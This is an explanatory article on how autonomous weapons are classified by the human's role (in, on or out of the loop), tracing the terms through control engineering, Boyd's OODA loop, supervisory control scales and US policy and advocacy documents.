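# Human in, on and out of the loop: classifying weapon autonomy by the role of the human

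## The three categories and the terms they use

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop are three categories for weapons that can carry out some part of an attack by themselves. The categories sort these weapons by what a person still does. Military staffs, lawyers, campaigners and journalists use them. The "loop" is the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in a shot.

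Suppose a warship has a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles. A radar searches the sky, a computer picks out objects closing fast on the ship, and motors aim the barrels at them. The crew can set the gun to any of three modes, and a missile has just come over the horizon.

A weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. For example, a ship's gun can have a mode in which it tracks a suspected missile, shows it to a sailor at a console and holds fire until the sailor presses a key. A sailor who suspects that the target is a friendly helicopter can keep the gun from firing by doing nothing.

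When the crew turns the switch, the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria without waiting for anyone, while the same sailor watches the same display with a stop button in reach. The human is now on the loop, meaning that the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the sailor hesitates, the gun fires, whereas before, hesitating kept it from firing.

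At the last setting, the gun behaves as it did at the previous one, but the stop button does not work or nobody is at the console. The human is out of the loop, which means that after activation the weapon selects and engages targets and no one can intervene.

The three-way switch is an illustration, but guns of this kind have existed for decades. The US Navy first installed its Phalanx gun on a ship in 1980. *Losing Humanity*, a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, quotes the Navy's claim that Phalanx performs every step from search to kill assessment autonomously. The report describes the human role in defensive systems of this type, where there is one, as limited to accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

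| Category | Who selects the target | What the person can still do after activation | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person, by choosing the target or approving one that the machine proposes | Approve or refuse each engagement; if the choice came before launch, perhaps nothing more | Remotely piloted armed drone, such as the Reaper |
| Human on the loop | The weapon | Watch, and stop the weapon before it fires or fires again | Ship's defensive gun, such as Phalanx |
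| Human out of the loop | The weapon | Nothing | Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radar emitters |

The table has two middle columns because the categories depend on two separate facts: who selects the target, which separates "in" from the other two, and whether anyone can still stop the weapon, which separates "on" from "out". A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft therefore counts as in the loop, even though the pilot cannot call it back and has no more control over it in flight than the crew has over the gun at its last setting.

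Some weapons do not fit neatly into one row. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls Harpy only "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. The German base-defence gun Mantis may not belong in the middle row. Its operator "only has to monitor" the system, according to a description that Human Rights Watch quotes, and the organisation could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If it did not, the human was out of the loop. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, also emphasises the power to intervene. According to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, the paper describes an on-the-loop weapon as one that can fire without approval, but whose future firing a person can stop. That wording allows for a first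 shot that nobody had time to prevent.

### Activation, selection, engagement

Activation is the human act, either launching the weapon or switching it to an automatic mode, after which the weapon may act by itself. On the ship, activation means turning the switch, which may happen hours before any missile arrives. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

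Target selection means determining which object or person to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The word "select" can suggest more deliberation than takes place when a machine does this. According to Outlook India's account of the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares them with a target profile, a pattern that people have defined beforehand. The weapon has selected a target when the two match. When a machine proposes a target and a person approves it, the person counts as having selected it under these categories. This convention is easier to accept when an attentive sailor considers a single missile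 than when an operator approves the hundredth proposal of a long shift.

Engagement is the application of force to the selected target, for example by firing shells at it or flying a drone into it. Selection and engagement are two steps in the kill chain, which runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A weapon remains "in the loop" even if software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks targets and times the shot, as long as a person makes the selection.

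These arrangements involve an operator and a commander. The operator runs the weapon, as the sailor does at the console. The American directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the term still means a human, even though Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon had deleted the word "human" before "operator" in its 2023 revision. The commander has authority over the operation and decides whether to use the weapon at all, where, for how long and under what rules. On the ship, the commander is the officer who orders the switch turned. The "human" in the three phrases is normally the operator, though the commander may have made most of the important decisions before the operator sits down.

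The directive's glossary does not define activation, engagement, commander or kill chain. Activation is the surprising omission, because the phrase "once activated" appears at the start of the American definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### The mode fixes the category

The ship's gun had the same barrels, radar and software at all three settings. When the crew turned the switch, they changed only the arrangement between the sailor and the machine. "Human on the loop" describes that arrangement. Calling a gun "an on-the-loop weapon" is shorthand, and it misleads whenever the gun has another setting.

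A single weapon can fit more than one category. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can run a whole mission while a person supervises. Yet according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must decide whether to engage a target the drone has found. By his account, the drone is used with a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch reported that South Korea's SGR-1, a fixed sentry robot installed for testing along the border with North Korea in 2010, could not at the time fire without a human command. It also cited an engineering journal's report that the robot had an automatic mode "in which it can make the decision".

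The Pentagon's rules take account of such switches. They call a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or target groups selected by an operator. Such a weapon is exempt from a special review by senior officials only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. If it has both kinds of mode, the Pentagon treats it as autonomous, and three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits a short list of exceptions, such as supervised defence of bases and crewed ships against incoming attack. Who chose the target in a given attack still depends on the mode in use at the time.

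Hardware does limit which categories a weapon can fit. A gun that cannot tell a missile from a bird is not much use without a person, and a drone with no radio or cable link to its operator cannot have anyone on the loop after launch. A drone with a radio link can change category in mid-flight against its owner's wishes. If the enemy jams the signal that carries the stop command, the human goes from on the loop to out of it, unless the designers made the drone break off when it loses contact.

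Inspecting a weapon may therefore not reveal its category. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to use visual recognition. According to Outlook India, the New York Times reported that people had directed the drone to the station and the software had then picked the specific target, probably propane tanks. The assessment came from Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Wreckage can show that a drone could select a target, but it is much weaker evidence of what the operator saw, approved or could have stopped.

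### What the categories leave out

The categories depend on the human's role, so a simple system can have less human involvement than a sophisticated one. Harpy dates from the early 1990s and only homes in on radar emissions, yet it is in the bottom row of the table, with no human in the loop. Avengers, a Ukrainian artificial intelligence (AI) platform, is more sophisticated. It analyses video from drones and cameras and, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets it finds, so the human is in the loop.

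Some writers want the terms to reflect how sophisticated a machine is. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor whom Human Rights Watch quotes, reserves "autonomous" for robots that operate in open, unstructured surroundings. He calls a machine "automatic" if it runs a fixed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car. By his definitions, a gun like Phalanx is closer to automatic, and Human Rights Watch classed it that way. The distinction is sensible, since a missile over open sea is far easier to recognise than a fighter in a village. But it is separate from the loop categories, and a purely automatic gun with nobody in position to stop it still has the human out of the loop.

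The categories are also not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India points out. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty framework that has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers but none on autonomous weapons. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but states left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Existing humanitarian law already applies to every weapon in the table. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and even a pilot who approves each shot can break all of these rules.

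National definitions can also change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Why the sorting matters

Officials, campaigners and companies use these terms, or similar phrases, in their promises and demands, and small differences in wording matter. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence said that it had no current intention of developing systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". Read strictly, the statement excludes weapons with a human out of the loop. It is much less clear whether it excludes those with a human on the loop, where a person could intervene but usually will not. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons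 must remain under human control, which a government could sincerely say with a human either in or on the loop in mind. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" is narrower, provided that the speaker means the category and not merely that a person is nearby.

Proposed prohibitions depend on the same boundaries. When Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", it included weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to count. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, instead wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

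According to Just Security, arms makers will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Such a dispute is hard to settle, or even to follow, while "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

The three terms fit the ship's gun better than they fit most attacks. An attack involves many decisions, from where to search to when to fire, and a person may make some of them while software makes the others. A person who formally approves or supervises may have no time to judge, because the machine works too fast or proposes too many targets. And a person who is "out of the loop" when the weapon fires may still have exercised a good deal of control by setting the area, the period and the kind of target before activating it.

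## Where the word "loop" came from

Engineers, simulator builders and fighter tacticians all used the word "loop" before anyone classified autonomous weapons by it, and each group meant something different. For a control engineer, a person in the loop was steering something. For a simulator builder, the phrase meant that a real person sat at the controls instead of a mathematical model of one. For a fighter tactician, the loop was a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting that ought to run faster than the enemy's. The terms used for weapons draw on all three meanings, but their central idea, a person who permits or forbids a shot, comes more directly from research on remote-controlled manipulators. Engineers in that field had to work out how much a machine could do before it needed an operator's approval.

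### The gunner as part of the machine

In a feedback loop, a device measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and then measures the resulting temperature. The loop is the closed path from measurement to action and back. If the path is broken at any point, the heater no longer responds to the temperature.

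A person can fill part of that path. In the Second World War, a soldier aiming a power-driven gun saw a gap between his sights and the target and turned a handle. A motor swung the gun, the gap changed, and he turned the handle again. Before the war, British researchers had doubted that mathematics could describe someone in this position, since a pilot changes his methods from one aircraft to the next. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO, McRuer and Krendel (1974) argue that the bigger obstacle was the lack of any theory of feedback control. That theory matured in the early 1940s, just as armies acquired complex weapons that needed human operators to function.

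They name Arnold Tustin, an English electrical engineer, as the pioneer. Tustin measured how gunners moved the handle in response to the aiming error. He hoped to find a roughly linear law, so that engineers could use the same equations for a gunner as for an automatic servomechanism, a motor that drives an error towards zero. He found that, to a useful approximation, the speed of the handle depended on the size of the error and how fast it was changing, after a delay about as long as the nerves need to respond. The gunners also made jerky, apparently haphazard movements, which Tustin called the "remnant". The delay limited accuracy, however good the controls were. Tustin's equations described only how the gunners aimed and did not address whether they should fire.

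### The crossover model and its limit

After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar measurements on pilots. McRuer and Krendel describe tests in which an instructor pilot watched a screen showing only the error and moved a stiff stick to keep the error at zero while an irregular signal disturbed it. The experimenters then changed what the stick controlled. When the stick's position set the speed of the simulated machine, the pilot moved it in proportion to what the error had been 0.14 seconds earlier. When its position set the acceleration, which is harder to manage because the machine keeps moving after the stick is centred, he responded to how fast the error was changing, and his delay rose to 0.43 seconds.

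The pilot's behaviour changed a great deal, but the behaviour of pilot and machine taken together hardly changed. That regularity is the basis of the crossover model, which a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare introduces by treating the human and the machine as a team. Around one particular frequency, the pair behaves like an integrator with a delay. An integrator is anything whose output changes at a rate proportional to its input, as the level in a bath rises at a rate set by the tap. If m is the machine's position and e is the error, the model is

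dm/dt = ω_c · e(t − τ)

Here τ (tau) is the total delay and ω_c is the crossover frequency, which measures how vigorously the pair corrects an error. The loop largely corrects errors that fluctuate much more slowly than ω_c and barely affects those that fluctuate much faster.

The delay limits how large ω_c can be. Suppose that the target stands still at zero. The error is then the machine's position with the sign reversed, so dm/dt = −ω_c · m(t − τ). Now suppose that the machine is swinging to and fro at a constant size A, so that m(t) = A sin ωt. Putting this into the equation gives

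ω cos ωt = −ω_c sin(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides match at every moment if ω = ω_c and ωτ = π/2, because −sin(x − π/2) equals cos x. A swing that neither grows nor dies away therefore occurs when ω_c τ = π/2. Gentler corrections let the swing die away, and stronger ones make it grow. The pair is stable only if

ω_c < π/(2τ)

At the limit, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and the integrator adds another quarter, so a push meant to reduce the swing reinforces it instead. Someone who keeps turning a shower tap because the hot water takes several seconds to arrive has exceeded this limit.

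With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the limit is about 6.3 radians a second, or one full swing a second. For any delay, a swing at the limit lasts four times as long as the delay. A person cannot stabilise anything faster by trying harder, because stronger corrections raise ω_c and make the swing worse.

The human limit varies with the task because the delay does. The instructor pilot's delays of 0.14 and 0.43 seconds correspond to limits of about 1.8 and 0.6 swings a second. Pilots also stay below the limit. In one set of measurements that McRuer and Krendel reproduce, the crossover frequency was 4.75 radians a second with a delay of 0.18 seconds, a little over half of what the formula allows. These figures came from motivated, well-trained men giving one task their full attention in undisturbed surroundings, so they are closer to a best case than to a gunner's performance under fire.

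The model is also an approximation for one kind of task, in which the operator sees only the error. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019), in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, call it the most common model of manual control but "severely limited" in describing realistic behaviour. Drivers, for instance, look at the road ahead and can begin to turn before any error appears. Engineers still use the phrase in their own sense. When Tohidi and Yildiz (2022), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, write of "human-in-the-loop" stability analysis, they mean what Tustin would have meant, a person whose movements help to determine whether the whole system is stable.

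### A real person in the test rig

People who build simulators use "in the loop" to describe whatever is real in a test. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect an actual component, such as a missile's seeker, to a computer that simulates the rest of the missile and the target. In a man-in-the-loop test, the real component is a person. The aircraft may be simulated, but a real pilot flies it, and the outcome depends on the pilot's actions. AcqNotes' *Human in the Loop*, a reference page on US defence procurement, recommends man-in-the-loop simulations for training and contrasts them with simulations that run without human intervention.

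The practice of putting a human in the loop is easier to date than the phrase. Between 1952 and 1954, psychologists and programmers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, simulated enemy attacks on a radar station to see how its staff behaved. According to *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a conference paper on the history of this work, the psychologists struggled to stand back and observe because the simulation required them to intervene constantly. They used the term "man-machine systems". By the end of the decade, RAND was recommending the method to designers. In *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems*, Geisler (1959) proposed it as a way to write specifications for Air Force control systems long before anyone would use them. By control systems he meant organisations that plan and direct resources, rather than devices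 such as a gunner's handle.

Belsley (1963), in *Man-Machine System Simulation*, explained that aircraft designers wanted skilled pilots in their experiments because these pilots could report what was wrong with a design as well as fly it, which made them additional experimenters. Belsley admitted that the method had serious practical and theoretical deficiencies but thought the wider scope of the experiments more than made up for them.

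These titles and descriptions use the term "man-machine". The phrase "man in the loop" appears in American spaceflight engineering of the 1960s, where it has the control engineer's meaning of a pilot who helps to steer a vehicle. The simulator sense may well have grown out of that one, since a pilot in a simulator closes the same kind of loop, but these works don't show whether it did.

A person in the loop of a simulation does not necessarily have any authority. A trainee at a mock radar console is in the loop even if the exercise gives him no power to stop anything. In a test report, the phrase means that the human reactions in the results are real.

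### Boyd's cycle and the race to decide

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a strategist, wanted to explain why American F-86 fighters did so well against Soviet-built MiG-15s in the Korean War, even though the MiG could outperform the F-86 in some respects, including climb. He pointed to the F-86's better all-round view and its powered controls, which let the pilot switch between manoeuvres more quickly. According to Marra and McNeil's *Understanding “the Loop”* (2013), Boyd concluded that the advantage went to the pilot who made faster and more accurate decisions and could disrupt the opponent's decision-making.

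Boyd divided the process into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the initials give the OODA loop its name. A pilot observes a glint above and to the left. He orients himself by working out that the glint is an enemy fighter diving too fast to turn tightly. He decides to turn towards it, and he acts by moving the stick. The enemy reacts, the situation changes, and the pilot observes again.

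The drawing Boyd published in a briefing of the mid-1990s is more complicated than the circle most people know. Its largest part is orientation, which contains the pilot's previous experience, cultural traditions and genetic inheritance as well as new information. Feedback runs from both the decision and the action to observation. Two more arrows, labelled "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action. The arrow to action skips the decision, so in Boyd's version many actions involve no separate moment at which someone decides. A practised pilot who sees a familiar threat, for example, rolls his aircraft without weighing the options, because his orientation has already supplied the response.

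Military doctrine adopted the simpler circle and emphasized its speed above all. The US Marine Corps' 1997 manual *Warfighting*, which Marra and McNeil quote, held that whoever completes the cycle faster "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle". The theory had explained how one pilot outwits another, but it came to be used in arguments about whether pilots were too slow. In 2009 the US Air Force gave the potential to compress the cycle as one of the most important reasons to rely more on uncrewed aircraft, and the same plan forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop".

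In *Letting Go of the Loop*, Heins (2018), an Air Force major writing at the US Naval War College, takes the argument to its conclusion. He expects that some adversary will automate killing to make its OODA loop too fast for America to react. The United States would then have to automate as well or lose the engagement. He may be right about the incentive, but he takes the value of speed from Boyd's theory and assumes that the automated weapons will be accurate. A ship's gun could complete the loop in half the usual time and still shoot down a friendly helicopter.

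Marra and McNeil hold that people who debate whether humans are in, on or out of the loop are talking about the OODA loop, and they go on to grade drones by its four steps. Their account fits the Air Force's plan fairly well but oversimplifies the history. The engineering usage is older, and Boyd's cycle originally described one person's thinking, so it did not divide work between an operator and a machine. Heins, writing five years later, distinguishes two loops. He defines "in" and "on" by the operator's authority in a "decision loop", where the operator must approve an action or may intervene to stop it. He then introduces the commander's OODA loop, which concerns how long the whole process takes, as "another decision loop" that an enemy could disrupt.

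### Supervisory control

Engineers had meanwhile been dividing work between people and machines for a more practical reason, the delay in controlling distant machines. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and as long to return, so someone on Earth who steers a mechanical arm there by watching a screen faces a delay of at least 2.6 seconds. Adding a human delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the crossover limit to about one swing every 11 seconds. In laboratory tests with long delays, operators stopped steering continuously and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result and moved again.

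In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed supervisory control as a way round the delay. A person sets goals and monitors progress, while a machine closes the fast control loop. For the arm on the Moon, a computer beside the arm would run the inner loop, reading the arm's sensors and driving its motors with no transmission delay to destabilise them. The person on Earth would run the outer loop, telling the computer to grip a handle and pull until it met resistance, watching what happened, and then giving a new instruction or stopping. The outer loop can run as slowly as the radio link requires, provided that the inner loop can operate without the person in the meantime.

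The same difficulty arises under the sea, where a vehicle without a cable communicates mainly by sound. A technical report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory, records that the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on undersea manipulators. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe a working computer-controlled arm system called SUPERMAN. The operator dealt with the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer with the well-defined ones. This was military research, but the machines were for searching and for recovering and handling objects.

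By the early 1980s the arrangement had spread to many workplaces. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A sailor who watches an automatic gun from a console has such a job. Human factors researchers later used "out of the loop" to describe the effects of such jobs on attention and skill, which is a different meaning from the weapons category of the same name.

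Supervisory control did not specify how much the computer should do before it consulted the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, laid out the possibilities on a ten-level scale. The right-hand column of the table adds the loop categories from the later weapons debate.

| Level | Who does what | Loop category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | In |
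| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | In |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | In |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | In |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time | On |
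| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | Out |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Out |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if its program determines that it should | Out |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to tell the person | Out |

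Levels 5 and 6 match almost exactly what weapons writers later called "in the loop" and "on the loop". At both levels the computer has picked the action and the person can prevent it. If the person does nothing, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6, which is also the difference between the first two settings of the ship's gun. The resemblance does not prove that weapons writers took their categories from undersea robotics, and some of them probably arrived at the distinction on their own.

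Level 6 also depends on how long the person has to intervene. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action, but in a 2000 restatement by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which many later authors use, the human has only a restricted time to veto it. Both versions put the human on the loop, although an operator with a minute to check a target is in a very different position from one with two seconds.

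The match with the weapons terms is looser further down the table. An operator who cannot stop a gun's first burst but can stop the second is at level 7 for the first and level 6 for the second. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, that operator would be on the loop throughout, because a person can stop the weapon's future firing. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. That may matter a good deal to a commander who has to investigate a strike, but the three loop categories do not cover it. Critics object to any single scale of this kind, but this one has lasted well as a list of ways to share one decision.

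### From steering to permission

Weapons engineers applied "man in the loop" to weapons as well as to test rigs. Henry (2005), in the master's thesis *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation*, uses the phrase for the weapon under test and treats simulation as the means of testing it. Some air-launched missiles of that generation, including the US Navy's SLAM-ER, sent pictures from the missile's nose back to an aircraft, where a crew member could adjust the aim until shortly before impact. The crew member was in the loop in two ways. He corrected an error he could see, as Tustin's gunner did, and he decided what the missile would hit, a decision he could change while the link lasted.

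A missile that follows its target by itself makes its own corrections, but a person still chooses the target, and the later terms refer only to that choice. On the ship's gun, motors and a computer keep the barrels on a fast-moving missile at every setting of the three-way switch, because no person could make the corrections quickly enough. A control engineer would therefore say that the sailor is outside the aiming loop even when the gun waits for the key press, the setting that people in the weapons debate describe as having a human in the loop.

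Mistakes are easier to correct in a continuous loop than after a single approval. When a gunner in Tustin's tests turned the handle too far, he saw the error in his sights and turned it back a moment later, so no single correction mattered much. A sailor who presses the key for the wrong target, such as a helicopter, also sees the error, but only after the shells have left the barrel. That information can improve the next decision but comes too late to save the helicopter. Within one engagement, the sailor approves the action once, before it happens, and anything resembling a feedback loop appears only over a series of engagements.

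The mathematics does not carry over either. A quarter of a second is a reasonable estimate of the delay when a trained person moves a dot back to the centre of a screen. Working out whether the dot is a missile or an airliner can require a radio call, a second sensor or a longer look, and the time needed depends on the evidence as much as on the operator's reaction speed.

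## How the categories entered weapons policy and advocacy

The loop terms entered weapons policy between 2009 and 2012. In 2009, US Air Force planners used them to forecast how people would work with future drones. In November 2012, campaigners used them to define the weapons they wanted governments to ban. Two days later, the Pentagon issued rules that made nearly the same distinctions without mentioning a loop.

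### A warning and a forecast in 2009

The American political scientist P. W. Singer published *Wired for War*, a book about military robots, in 2009. He also wrote about C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx gun that US forces first took to bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. In a passage that Human Rights Watch later quoted, Singer argued that people took part in the gun's decisions mainly when they programmed it. During an attack, he wrote, the operator "really only exercises veto power", with half a second to use it, and few operators would challenge what they took to be the machine's better judgment. This describes a human on the loop, whereas a US Army publication placed the operator in the loop by saying that the operator certifies each target.

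The Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* forecast a shift from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop". Its planners described the new role as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", but did not add that the person monitoring could stop anything. They then predicted that advances in AI would let systems make combat decisions, within legal and policy limits, "without necessarily requiring human input". That would put the human out of the loop, although the planners did not use the phrase there.

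Other American plans of the period were just as ambitious. A roadmap for ground robots, for example, gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. But the Pentagon also pledged to keep decisions about force, and the choice of individual targets for lethal force, under human control "for the foreseeable future". Human Rights Watch welcomed the Pentagon's assurances but pointed out that they left officials free to change the policy as the technology improved.

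### Two documents in one week

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. They argued that weapons able to select and engage targets without human intervention could not comply with humanitarian law, and they called for a treaty to ban them. To explain which weapons they meant, they set out the three loop categories, which they presented as a common way of dividing robotic weapons.

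*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The term covers out-of-the-loop weapons and also on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. The report does not specify how limited the supervision must be, whether in seconds to react or in weapons per operator.

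Human Rights Watch did not intend the proposed ban to cover C-RAM, even though its operator has only half a second to veto an attack. The organisation classed C-RAM as automatic, like Phalanx, because the gun operates in structured surroundings and its job is to destroy incoming munitions from a fixed position. The proposed ban therefore depended on a weapon's surroundings and targets as well as on the role of the human, while the loop categories describe only the human's role.

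Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November, two days after *Losing Humanity* was published. The Pentagon almost certainly did not write the directive as a reply, because it assigns detailed duties to ten sets of officials, and agreeing on those would have taken longer than two days.

The US Department of Defense set stricter rules for weapons that gave humans a smaller role. Semi-autonomous weapons, even lethal ones, could go through the ordinary approval process. So could human-supervised autonomous weapons, if they did not select people as targets and only defended crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers. Autonomous weapons without supervision could go through the ordinary process only if they used non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.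 Any other use had to go to the three senior officials for both rounds of approval.

Campaigners disagreed about what the directive amounted to. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud (2012) wrote that it looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the proposed ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium", with possible waivers. The disagreement was about how three officials would use their power, since the directive would work as a moratorium if they refused every request but as a licensing scheme if they routinely agreed.

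### The definitions side by side

The description of the directive as a moratorium comes from Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013. The review also matched the terms in *Losing Humanity* with the Pentagon's, and the table below follows that comparison.

| Loop category | Human Rights Watch's definition | Pentagon's term in 2012 | Pentagon's definition |
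|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A robot that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command | Semi-autonomous weapon system | A weapon meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | A robot that can select targets and deliver force while an operator oversees it and can override it | Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end engagements before damage reaches unacceptable levels |
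| Human out of the loop | A robot that can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction | Autonomous weapon system, which also includes human-supervised systems | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator |
| Human out of the loop, or on the loop with very limited supervision | "Fully autonomous weapon" | No equivalent | No equivalent |

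The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion. Human Rights Watch's "fully autonomous weapons" are a subset of the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems", which also include weapons under effective human supervision. For example, the ship's gun at its second setting fires by itself, but a sailor has a stop button. The Pentagon classes the gun as an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch classes it as having a human on the loop, and does not consider it fully autonomous if the sailor has a real chance to use the button. If someone disconnects the button, the gun fits both terms.

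An official and a campaigner can disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist and both be right by their own definitions. The official can say that the US Navy has had autonomous weapons since it installed Phalanx in 1980, and the campaigner can answer, as Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012, that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist".

The definitions also differ in when they start to apply. The Pentagon considers whether a weapon, "once activated", needs any "further" intervention. Human Rights Watch wrote "without any human input or interaction", which, read literally, would exclude Harpy, because a person has to launch it, and practically every other weapon too. The organisation presumably did not mean this, since elsewhere it describes the danger as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, but the Pentagon's wording is clearer on this point.

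The review also describes semi-autonomous weapons a little too broadly. Human Rights Watch wrote that they engage "specific targets or types of targets" that a person has selected. The Pentagon's term is "specific target groups", and its 2023 glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a particular model of tank. If choosing a type were enough, an operator could tell a drone to attack any tank of one model within 50 kilometres and still count as in the loop.

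The two vocabularies also cover different weapons. Human Rights Watch applied its categories to unmanned weapons, whereas the directive includes weapons on crewed ships and aircraft. The Pentagon left mines and cyber weapons out of the directive, even though a buried mine goes off with no one in a position to stop it.

### The supposed requirement for a human in the loop

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who managed requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that the military did not "have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that military leaders often misunderstand the directive. It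 quotes Pelini as an example and calls him "simply wrong".

The directive's central sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise judgment without approving each target. Suppose the ship's captain checks that no friendly aircraft are within range, orders the gun to its third setting for ten minutes and then has it switched back. The captain has exercised judgment, although nobody approves or can stop an individual shot. Whether that level is "appropriate" depends on the circumstances and, for most autonomous weapons, on the three senior officials.

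The Pentagon did not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch asked in its 2013 review whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard. The directive does not address this, and the organisation conceded that a concrete definition would be difficult so early on.

The conditions for approval in the 2012 edition did not require a human in the loop, since none of them called for a person to select or approve the target. The officials had to ensure, among other things, that the design allowed appropriate human judgment, that the weapon would finish its engagements in the time its commander intended or else stop or request more input, and that the tests covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. They also needed a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive every condition except the legal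 review.

Pelini's mistake is more striking given his field. The directive let supervised weapons select their own targets without senior approval for only a few jobs, and one of them was defending a crewed base against a sudden drone attack. If he meant only that nobody had given his office permission to field a weapon with a human out of the loop, he was closer to the truth, but he attributed the restriction to department-wide policy.

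Others had also misread the directive from the beginning as requiring a human in the loop. Six days after Carter signed it, *Defense News* ran a headline saying that it "Keeps Man in the Loop". In 2013, Human Rights Watch credited the Pentagon with recognising a "basic requirement" for a human in the loop in decisions to use lethal force, although the same review describes the exemptions and waivers that make this untrue.

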